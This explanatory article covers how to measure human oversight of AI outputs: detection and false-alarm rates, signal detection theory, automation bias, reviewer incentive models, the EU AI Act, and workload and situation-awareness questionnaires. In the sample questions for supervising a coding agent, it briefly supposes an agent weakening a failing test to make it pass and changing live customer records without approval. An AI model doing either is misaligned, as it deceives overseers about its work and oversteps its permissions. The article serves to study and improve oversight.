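# Measuring How Well People Oversee AI Systems

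## What human oversight of AI outputs is, and what makes it effective

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces or does, and step in when something is wrong. Hospitals, lenders, employers and public authorities use it because AI systems make mistakes that their developers cannot fully remove. The person checking, called the reviewer, can accept an output, change it or stop it. Experiments and records can help to show whether reviewers catch the mistakes.

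Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, illustrate their account of oversight with a case from radiology. An AI tool reads CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of bleeding. Suppose it gives one scan a low probability, and a radiologist looks at the images, agrees and signs the report. The patient gets the same result as they would have without the radiologist, and if there is a bleed, it goes undetected. The radiologist's approval is useful only if they would have objected had the tool been wrong. Signed reports cannot show this, however many there are, but a record of what the radiologist did about scans that the tool got wrong could.

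### Kinds of oversight

The radiologist checks a finished output, and the hospital does not act on the result until someone signs. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through many actions such as running commands or editing files, can instead pause before a risky action and wait for a person to approve it. The reviewer then judges one action at a time and may not see clearly where the sequence is heading.

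Alternatively, the agent runs without waiting for approval, while a person watches and interrupts if it goes wrong. Doing nothing then amounts to approval. Timing also matters in a way that it does not for a report awaiting signature, because a supervisor who notices a minute after the agent deletes a database has detected the error too late to prevent it.

An audit comes later still. A senior radiologist might reread the scans behind fifty of last month's reports. Some patients may already have been harmed by then, but the audit can show how often the tool errs and how often front-line colleagues miss its errors, and the hospital can then restrict or replace the tool. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, in which people halt or correct single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns and then retrain the system or redesign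 the task. They add a compliance layer, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can then still act before the output takes effect. But oversight is hard to measure without audits, because day-to-day review leaves no record of the errors that nobody noticed.

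Lawyers often use a different set of labels. A human "in the loop" takes part in each decision. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that a human "on the loop" monitors an automated process, while a human "in command" keeps general control over whether to use the system at all. These labels describe the person's role, which is useful for drafting rules, but they are little help in judging how well the person performs it. For example, a radiologist in the loop may study every scan or sign off without thinking.

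Effective oversight also depends on who reviews the outputs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained in how AI systems fail. A radiologist knows what a bleed looks like but may not know that the AI tool performs badly on scans from a particular machine. Someone who knows about that flaw but can't recognize a bleed would be no better able to review the outputs alone.

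### Four conditions, and a test in two parts

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that effective reviewers need four things, which together are also enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking. A broken stop button is a "pseudo-option", in Sterz and colleagues' term, and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower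 grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, so its members could not have corrected a grade however perceptive they were.

Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Self-control means that the reviewer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion or the job itself can take away this ability. If supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind must wander, then on this account the oversight fails, and blaming the individual would be a mistake.

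Fitting intentions are the least technical of the conditions and probably the hardest to verify. The reviewer has to want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Malice can make a reviewer fail to meet this condition, but Sterz and colleagues also describe more ordinary causes. A hiring manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the strongest candidates has two goals that can conflict. A reviewer who must file a written justification for each override may let a doubtful output pass to avoid defending the objection.

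On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and an effective overseer is someone who has both that responsibility and fitting intentions. In practice, an organisation that names a reviewer but withholds the power or the information to act is making that person take the blame for harm they cannot prevent.

The list is very useful for finding faults in an oversight arrangement before anything goes wrong. It has a gap as a measure, which the paper partly acknowledges: effectiveness comes in degrees, and the paper leaves open how much is enough in a given setting. Some conditions are easy to inspect. For example, anyone can press the stop button and see whether the machine halts. Epistemic access is harder to inspect because the definition requires "sufficient" knowledge, and the most direct way to find out whether a radiologist knows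 enough is to see whether they recognise the tool's errors. Gaube and colleagues include outcomes in the definition itself, assessing oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

On their account, effective oversight requires the reviewer to detect that something is wrong and then intervene in a way that works. Detection can fail because the relevant information never reaches the reviewer, or because the reviewer overlooks or misreads it. Intervention can fail because the reviewer lacks authority, skill or willingness, or because no workable action exists in the time left.

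Reviewers must both detect an error and correct it, so the two success rates multiply. If reviewers detect 80% of errors and correct 70% of those they detect, they prevent 56% of the errors from doing harm. A study that measures only detection would greatly overstate their protection. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, on which an automated system sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots came to distrust the system, but distrust was not enough to give them control of it. They had little insight into how it worked and inadequate training, so they hesitated or struggled to override it, and two fatal crashes followed in 2018 and 2019.

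### Hits, misses and false alarms

For the detection half of the test, each review of a single output has four possible outcomes, because the output is either right or wrong and the reviewer either accepts it or objects. The table lists the outcomes by name, with invented numbers for 1,000 scans. The tool is wrong on 20 of them, so the prevalence of errors is 2%.

| | AI output is wrong (20 scans) | AI output is right (980 scans) |
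|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer objects** | Hit: 16 | False alarm: 49 |
| **Reviewer accepts** | Miss: 4 | Correct acceptance: 931 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer reports, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly reports as errors, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. These rates describe the reviewer and are easy to confuse with prevalence, which describes the outputs being reviewed.

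A second radiologist who approves everything without looking would be "correct" on 980 of 1,000 scans, or 98%. The radiologist in the table, who catches four errors in five, is correct on 947, or 94.7%. Ranking the two by overall accuracy puts the one who never looks first, which is absurd because it treats an overlooked bleed and an unnecessary second look as equally bad. Any organisation that reports only how often its reviewers were right risks ranking them this way.

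The prevalence of errors also affects how likely an objection is to be justified. In the table, the radiologist objects to the tool's output on 65 scans, and only 16 of those objections, about a quarter, are justified. If the tool were wrong on 200 scans in 1,000 and the radiologist's rates stayed the same, there would be 160 hits and 40 false alarms, so four in five objections would be justified.

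At low prevalence, a fairly good reviewer can therefore introduce more errors than they correct. If every objection reversed the tool's finding, the radiologist in the table would correct 16 errors and introduce 49. The actual result depends on what happens after an objection. A second reading by a colleague would filter out many of the false alarms but take more time. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce errors and bias. They reserve the word "synergy" for the demanding case in which reviewers intervene on wrong outputs and leave good ones alone, so that the reviewers and the system do better together than either would alone.

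Raw detection rates are also limited because a reviewer can raise them just by objecting more often. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore separates sensitivity, or how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones, from the readiness to object.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. It need not come from laziness, since, as Sterz and colleagues note, it is rational for a busy person to turn to other work when a system has been right for months. If nothing bad follows, the habit becomes what the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". The order in which people see information matters too, because a judge who sees a high risk score before reading the file will tend to notice the facts that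 fit the score. One remedy is to withhold the AI output until the reviewer has formed a view, though people tend to like a system less when it forces them to think first.

Automation bias is hard to prove from frequent agreement alone. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using HART, a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool, and the EDPS treats this as a classic case of automation bias. It may be, but officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right or that used the same facts they did. Cases in which the tool was wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

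People also become worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour than during it. The finding applies most directly to people who supervise a running agent through long, uneventful stretches, and less directly to people who read reports at their own pace.

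The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge added a longer-term worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to take over when the automation fails. But operators lose manual skills and working knowledge of a process when they no longer run it every day. They then have less practice and face harder situations, because only unusual failures reach them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the most investment in operator training.

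All three problems can get worse as the AI system improves. When errors are rarer, reviewers have more reason to rely on the system, wait longer between errors, and get less practice at catching them. A detection rate measured when the tool was wrong on one scan in five may not hold once it is wrong on one in fifty, even with the same radiologists. However, Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people successfully identified a system's errors, and they describe the overall evidence as mixed.

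### Legal duties and safety cases

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring (European Commission, *AI Act* overview). *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although knowing about a bias does not guarantee that they will resist it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

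Most of this corresponds to causal power and epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues find little in the article about intentions, and they note that it mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. The article sets no minimum detection rate and does not explicitly require testing whether reviewers catch errors. The measures need only be "appropriate and proportionate", which leaves courts and standards bodies to decide what counts as effective.

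As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated that month.

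Developers may also have to defend their reliance on reviewers in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the argument depends on a person catching the system's errors, developers need evidence that the person will catch them.

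## Detection theory: telling skill from the habit of approving

A reviewer may have a low detection rate because they can't recognise errors or because they approve anything without an obvious one. A high rate can likewise reflect a readiness to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people notice faint sounds and other physical signals, separates skill from these tendencies by combining the detection rate with the false alarm rate.

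### Overlapping evidence and a threshold

O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, introduce the theory with the example of a phone that may be ringing while the stereo is on. Some passages of music sound like a phone, so the listener can't always tell whether it is ringing. Someone who expects an important call will get up at the slightest hint of a ring. They will answer more real calls but also get up more often when the phone isn't ringing, though their hearing is no better.

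Each output leaves a reviewer with some degree of suspicion, which detection theory treats as a number on a single scale. Wrong outputs tend to arouse more suspicion than right ones, but a correct result on a blurry scan can look more suspicious than a wrong result on a clear one. The suspicion levels for right and wrong outputs therefore form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer sets a threshold and objects to everything above it. The share of wrong outputs above the threshold is the detection rate, H, and the share of right outputs above it is the false alarm rate, F. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

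Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before objecting, and a negative c means that they object readily. Both follow from the two rates:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The radiologist with the 80% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate has z values of 0.84 and −1.64, which give a d' of 2.49 and a c of 0.40. The table compares this radiologist with two invented colleagues.

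| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| A colleague who objects readily | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| A colleague who objects at random to 80% of results | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.84 |

The colleague who catches 95% of errors is no better than the radiologist at telling wrong results from right ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that people using different AI support tools can also get the same overall score but make different kinds of mistake, because they need different amounts of evidence before deciding.

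These formulas rely on the equal-variance assumption that the two curves have the same spread. AI errors could easily violate it, since some are absurd and others barely visible. The formulas would then give the same person a different d' at each threshold. O'Brien and Feldman describe checking for this by collecting ratings, say from one (certainly right) to six (certainly wrong), and calculating d' with the cut-off at each step of the scale. If the values differ systematically, a single d' is misleading.

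Small tests cause another problem, because z is infinite when a rate is 0% or 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction that adds half an event to each count and one to each total. This correction can badly distort d' when errors are rare. If a reviewer approves 1,000 scans without looking, and 20 of them are wrong, the corrected rates of flagging wrong and right scans are 2.4% and 0.05%. These rates give a d' of 1.3, although the reviewer has no sensitivity. With 20 wrong and 20 right scans, the same correction gives the correct d' of zero. A test meant to expose habitual approval therefore needs similar numbers of wrong and right outputs, or a different correction.

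### Unfair outputs and the missing answer key

Langer and colleagues argue for applying the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They count both as errors because a person overseeing a high-risk system must catch both. The theory is useful here because it separates influences that call for different remedies. For example, a hiring manager who fails to flag unfair rankings may not recognise them, or may recognise them and hesitate to say so.

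The method is fairly straightforward for inaccuracy, because a later scan or a specialist can usually establish whether there was a bleed. For unfairness, someone must first choose a standard, as Langer and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a lending tool refuses a woman whose income falls just below its cut-off. If fairness means the same cut-off for everyone, the refusal is correct and a reviewer who objects raises a false alarm. The refusal may be an error, and the same objection a hit, if fairness means approving equal shares of men and women, so the reviewer's d' depends on which definition the researcher picked.

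Researchers can make the problem manageable by setting the standard themselves. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, taught participants a rule for deciding from three performance scores who deserved a pay raise. Participants then saw employees' names, portraits and scores, along with a panel's decisions, and flagged decisions that might be biased. Any decision that broke the rule counted as a signal. Across five studies, participants' expectations about who typically suffers or benefits from discrimination affected their criterion. Harm, meaning a refused raise, affected the criterion strongly but sensitivity only slightly. Reviewers who catch more unfair refusals than unfair favours may therefore just be more willing to object to refusals.

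The panel in those studies was a fictional group of human supervisors, and few real employers have a merit rule that everyone accepts. Some unfairness is also visible only when someone compares many cases. If a tool makes mistakes about both men and women but more about women, each mistake looks like an ordinary inaccuracy.

### Experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) gives enough detail to work through a real case. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores.

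The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention the seeded errors. After discarding seeded errors that an expert could not have verified from the video, they had 26 to compare with 80 scores that the AI had got about right. Counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the seeded errors and had a false alarm rate of 10%.

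The z values are −0.15 and −1.28, so d' is about 1.13 and c about 0.72. The experts were more suspicious of wrong scores than of correct ones, but the curves overlapped heavily, and the experts needed fairly strong evidence before they objected. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion of zero, they would have caught 71% of the errors but would also have objected to 29% of the correct scores.

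The agreement ratings allow a rough check of the equal-variance assumption. Dong and colleagues report that a seeded error received lower agreement than a correct score 77% of the time, with ties presumably counting as half. Two bell curves of equal width, 1.13 standard deviations apart, would give 79%, so the assumption fits reasonably well. Pooling twelve people into one d' hides any differences between them, and a rate based on 26 errors needs confidence bounds.

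Experts caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of those that were two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. With a false alarm rate of 10%, these rates give d' values of 0.73, 1.05 and 1.41. The d' value therefore depends on the errors as well as the reviewer, and a tester who plants only obvious errors will make reviewers look good. The whole group missed some errors, including one in a biology video that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All twelve experts accepted the explanation on their first viewing, but the AI system flagged the error.

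Experts who noticed a wrong AI score often left their own rating unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a seeded error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that recognising a problem does not necessarily lead to a revision, but the finding is weaker evidence of failed intervention than it may seem. The experts had already recorded their own ratings, so leaving them unchanged was often the right response to a bad suggestion, whereas a radiologist who notices that the AI is wrong and changes nothing lets the wrong result through.

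Now suppose reviewers with the same rates check 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong. They catch 44 of the 100 errors. They also object to 990 of the 9,900 correct outputs, so only 44 of their 1,034 objections, about 4%, are justified. In the study, where roughly a quarter of the scores were wrong, nearly 60% of objections were justified. When only 1% of outputs are wrong, whoever handles the objections will soon learn to expect false alarms.

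### When errors become rare

That projection assumes reviewers behave the same way at a 1% error rate as they did at 25%, and they probably don't. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites earlier research to claim that reviewers then check less and miss rare errors disproportionately. O'Brien and Feldman likewise expect people to report a signal less often as its frequency falls from 50% to 10%.

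Some of this is rational. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, expressed as how many times likelier the evidence must be to come from a wrong output than from a right one:

best threshold = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (stakes of a false alarm ÷ stakes of a miss)

If both mistakes matter equally and 1% of outputs are wrong, the threshold is 99. Someone with a d' of 1.13 would almost never find evidence that strong, so they would make the fewest mistakes by approving almost everything. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a model of people taking AI advice, in which being ready to accept the advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person.

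The formula also shows how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, to justify a given criterion. In the teaching study, the experts' criterion makes sense if a miss is about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of cases contained errors, the same criterion would make sense only if a miss were about 44 times as bad. That ratio is easy to accept for an overlooked brain bleed, but a reviewer who hasn't been told how bad a miss is has little reason to keep objecting at the old rate.

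Carelessness can produce the same fall in detection as a raised threshold, and the false alarm rate helps distinguish them. Suppose the detection rate drops from 44% to 22% as errors become rare. If false alarms drop from 10% to about 3%, d' is still 1.13 and the reviewers have only raised their threshold. If false alarms stay at 10%, d' has fallen to about 0.5, which suggests that they are looking less carefully. Telling reviewers how much a miss matters might correct a raised threshold. It would do less for carelessness, which may call for more time or fewer outputs per person.

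Even reviewers who keep trying can add less when the AI is usually right. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with an AI tool that became less accurate as the session went on. When the tool was right 90% of the time, participants using it were right only 81% of the time. Once its accuracy fell to 60% or below, they did better than the tool. The accuracy levels came in a fixed order, so the study cannot isolate the effect of rare errors.

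### The falling reward for checking

Checking takes time, and a better AI system gives people less reason to spend it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who does all the checking and bears all the consequences of missed errors. The worker is more likely to find an error the longer they look, but each extra minute helps less. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. As long as the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%, the worker's best policy lets an error through in about 0.85% of outputs. Below that rate, checking isn't worth the time.

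The worker's detection rate falls from about 92% when the AI is wrong on 10% of outputs to 58% at 2% and zero at 0.5%. Yet the share of outputs that still contain an error after review never rises. A falling detection rate is therefore not enough to show that oversight has failed. Anyone judging an arrangement also needs to know how many errors remain after review.

Lijo's result depends on the worker knowing the AI's error rate. If the worker thinks the rate is a tenth of its true value, up to ten times as many errors escape. Lijo tested the effect of false reassurance only on an AI reviewer, but *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also treats workers' misjudgments of AI ability as a reason better AI may not produce better joint results.

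Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school start from the fact that most reviewers don't bear the consequences of the errors they miss. According to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Organisations may then delay adopting a better system, prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or stop checking and accept occasional failures. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

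Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, while approving without looking catches none. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a reward for each output that turns out to be correct. If the AI errs on 10% of outputs, a check raises the chance of a correct output by eight percentage points, so the reward must be at least $12.50 to make checking worth the effort. At a 1% error rate, the reward must be at least $125, and at 0.1%, $1,250. Nearly all of that money goes to the reviewer for outputs the AI got right anyway.

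When 1% of outputs contain errors, society gains from the check if a missed error would do more than $125 of damage. But the employer has to pay almost $125 per output for the check, and would do so only if an error cost more than $15,000. If the damage is between $125 and $15,000, checking is worthwhile for society, but a profit-maximising employer won't pay for it.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If the reward rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to one divided by the AI's error rate. More elaborate payment rules based on accuracy can slow this growth, but the required payment still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

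How far this applies to real reviewers depends on several assumptions, including that pay can't go below zero. Without that limit, the employer in the example could pay a flat $1.25 per output and fine the reviewer $125 for each missed error. The incentive to check would be the same, and the net cost would be about $1 per output. Few employers can impose such fines, but a radiologist who misses a bleed may be sued or lose their licence if someone discovers the miss, which has a similar effect. The argument therefore applies better to people paid per item to label data than to licensed professionals.

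Yin and colleagues also assume that workers care only about pay and effort. Wharton's summary says that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from a model that leaves out norms.

When reviewers can predict where errors will fall, a smaller reward is enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose 80% of the errors fall in a tenth of the outputs, and reviewers can recognise that tenth. The error rate there is 8%, compared with 1% overall, so the reward needed for checking those outputs drops from $125 to about $16. Wharton's summary accordingly favours AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over AI that is uniformly reliable.

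Yin and colleagues propose seeding the outputs with errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of outputs contain a seeded error, a $25 bonus makes the $1 check worthwhile for the reviewer however good the AI becomes. It costs the employer about $1 per output, plus the expense of making the errors. Reviewers must be unable to spot the seeded errors without doing the check. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on real survey and protein data but simulated the workers, assuming a relationship between effort and accuracy, so the results don't show how people would respond.

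Their model also leaves out false alarms. Effort leads only to corrections, and a worker never spoils a correct output. This is a serious omission when reviewers only accept or object, because a reviewer with a d' of zero could collect every bonus by objecting to everything, unless the employer also deducted something for each false alarm.

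## Questionnaires and probes: measuring workload, awareness and trust

Reviewers may miss errors because they have too much to do, lose track of what the system is doing, or trust it too much to check, and a low detection rate doesn't show which. Researchers who study pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators have developed ways to measure each of these, and some now use them with people who check AI. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list workload and situation awareness among the human factors that shape oversight, but not among their examples of how to measure its effectiveness.

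### Workload

Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, in the 1980s, and researchers have since used it in cockpits, control rooms and laboratories. After a task, the person rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher rating always means more workload, though NASA acknowledges in the manual that this order confuses some people.

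The person then sees all 15 pairs of the six scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The weights account for differences in what people mean by workload, since some think mainly of time pressure and others of effort. The table shows invented answers for someone who has just supervised an AI agent.

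| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **865** |

Dividing 865 by 15 gives a workload score of 57.7. Some researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings, which here gives 44.2, so scores from the two methods aren't comparable. *Weight watchers* points out that the pairs don't let people say two scales matter equally. Anyone who answers consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, however much or little the scales really differ in importance.

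The performance rating is a particular problem in oversight because reviewers who miss every error without realizing it will probably think they did well, which lowers their workload score. A low score can therefore mean either that a reviewer is coping comfortably or that they have stopped checking.

Supervising an agent also involves quiet stretches followed by bursts of approval requests, and a single rating at the end blends them. NASA's manual allows people to rate segments separately, or to rate while watching a recording, and using a recording lost little information in two simulation studies. A researcher could replay the session and ask for separate ratings of watching, approving and repairing the agent's mistakes.

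Even then, the score won't show whether a supervisor struggled with difficult code or with finding it in the logs. For this reason, *Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development* (2025), a study of AI coding tools, used a different questionnaire that measures task difficulty, workflow overhead and productive thinking separately.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) used NASA-TLX to compare two ways of controlling an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. The six ratings averaged 29.8 with the new control system and 39.1 with a conversational agent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Only physical demand was significantly lower with the new system. Mental demand was also lower (41.5 versus 49.7), but that difference was well within the range of chance, so the new system may have reduced clicking and typing more than mental effort.

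Secondary tasks measure workload without a questionnaire. The person responds to a simple signal while doing the main task, and slower responses suggest that the main task is taking more of their attention. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 computer science students each read six short Java programs, with an AI chatbot available for three of the programs. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student responded by pressing a button attached to a finger.

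Students took 11.2% longer to respond when they had the chatbot, but their NASA-TLX ratings didn't change. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, which they took without it. White and colleagues conclude that the students misjudged their own effort. That may be right, but the students filled in the questionnaire after the quiz, and 20 people are too few to rule out a modest change in how hard the work felt.

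The finger button gets in the way of typing, so White and colleagues discarded responses from periods when students were typing. Someone who often types instructions to an agent would need another way to respond, such as a foot pedal.

### Freezing the task to test awareness

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. Her Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) was originally meant for evaluating aircraft cockpits. A researcher freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks the participant questions about the situation. The score is the percentage of correct answers, preferably reported for each level.

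The questions have to suit the job. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, developed a set of awareness measures for controllers working with automation, including a questionnaire about elements that controllers had identified as important. Interviews with experienced users could identify the important elements for AI agents. The sample questions below are for a developer supervising an agent that is updating a shop's payment software.

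| Level | Question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which of these four files has the agent changed in the last ten minutes? | Version history |
| Perception | Which of these can the agent do now: read customer records, change them, install software, publish to the live site? | Access settings |
| Comprehension | Could the agent alter a real customer's record without asking anyone? | Access settings, and which database it is connected to |
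| Comprehension | A failing test now passes. Did the agent fix the fault or weaken the test? | An expert reads the change |
| Projection | What will the agent do next if nobody intervenes? | Let it continue from the frozen state |
| Projection | Which of its coming actions will be the first that nobody can undo? | Let it continue from the frozen state |

A developer who knows that the agent can write to a database, but not that the database is live, would pass the second question and fail the third. Guessing alone gives a score of 25% on questions with four options and one right answer.

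Projection is harder to score because an agent can behave differently each time it continues from the same point. A researcher could restart it 20 times from the frozen state. If it deletes an old table 14 times and asks for approval six times, "delete the table" is the best answer, but a developer who expected a request for approval wasn't being careless. Asking developers how likely each action is would be fairer than asking for a single prediction.

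Freezing works well in a flight simulator because everything stops at once. People who supervise AI agents often have several running. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly work this way, eight of whom typically ran three sessions at a time. If a researcher blanks the screen while the agents keep working, the situation changes before the developer can look again, so the test itself reduces the awareness it is meant to measure.

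Pausing all the agents causes other problems. Outside services don't pause with them, so a login may expire or a long job may finish during the pause. Several agents may ask for approval the moment they resume. The developer also gets a rest from switching between agents, which is a large part of the work's difficulty. Pausing just one agent shows the developer which one the researcher is interested in.

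The list of questions also gets longer. Two questions at each of the three levels for three agents make 18, and at ten seconds each, the last answer comes three minutes after the screen went blank. By then, the answers depend as much on the developer's memory as on their awareness. It would be better to ask a few randomly chosen questions at each freeze, and to use a simulated environment in which the researcher can save and restore every agent's state. Because a question about permissions may prompt people to check permissions afterwards, the researcher should measure error detection in separate sessions.

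### Questions during the task, and self-ratings

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), operators answer questions while the task keeps running and the displays stay visible. Its developers reasoned that a skilled operator doesn't need to remember a fact if they know where to find it, so the main score is how long they take to answer. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, phoned air traffic controllers during a simulation and asked, for example, which of two aircraft was lower. The controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up the phone and about four more to answer. Researchers often treat the first delay as a sign of workload and the second as a measure of awareness.

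Someone supervising agents could get a chat message asking whether they are ready for a question, followed by one such as "Which agent can change the live database?" The work doesn't have to stop, so this method is easier to use with parallel agents and even in real work. But the question competes with the agents' own requests for the supervisor's attention, and if supervisors accept questions only in quiet moments, the method misses their busiest ones.

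Strybel and colleagues report that in some studies, asking people questions during the task worsened their performance and added to their workload. Jones and Endsley (2004), in *Use of Real-Time Probes for Measuring Situation Awareness*, found that scores on such questions correlated only weakly with SAGAT scores and also correlated with workload. A slow answer may therefore come from a supervisor who understands the situation but is busy.

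The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), originally for aircrew, asks people to judge their own awareness. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) sets out its ten items. Three concern the demands of the situation, such as its complexity. Four concern the supply of attention, such as concentration and spare capacity, and three concern understanding, such as the quality of the information. The score is understanding minus the excess of demand over supply:

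SART = U − (D − S)

Suppose a supervisor rates each item from 1 to 7, and the totals are 14 for understanding, 15 for demand and 18 for supply. The score is 14 − (15 − 18), or 17. If the supervisor then concentrates harder and supply rises to 22, the score goes up to 21 although they understand no more than before.

For this reason, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, analysed SART's demand, supply and understanding ratings separately. They also cite a study of control room operators in which the demand and supply ratings correlated with NASA-TLX ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort. Only the understanding ratings did not, so much of SART may just measure workload.

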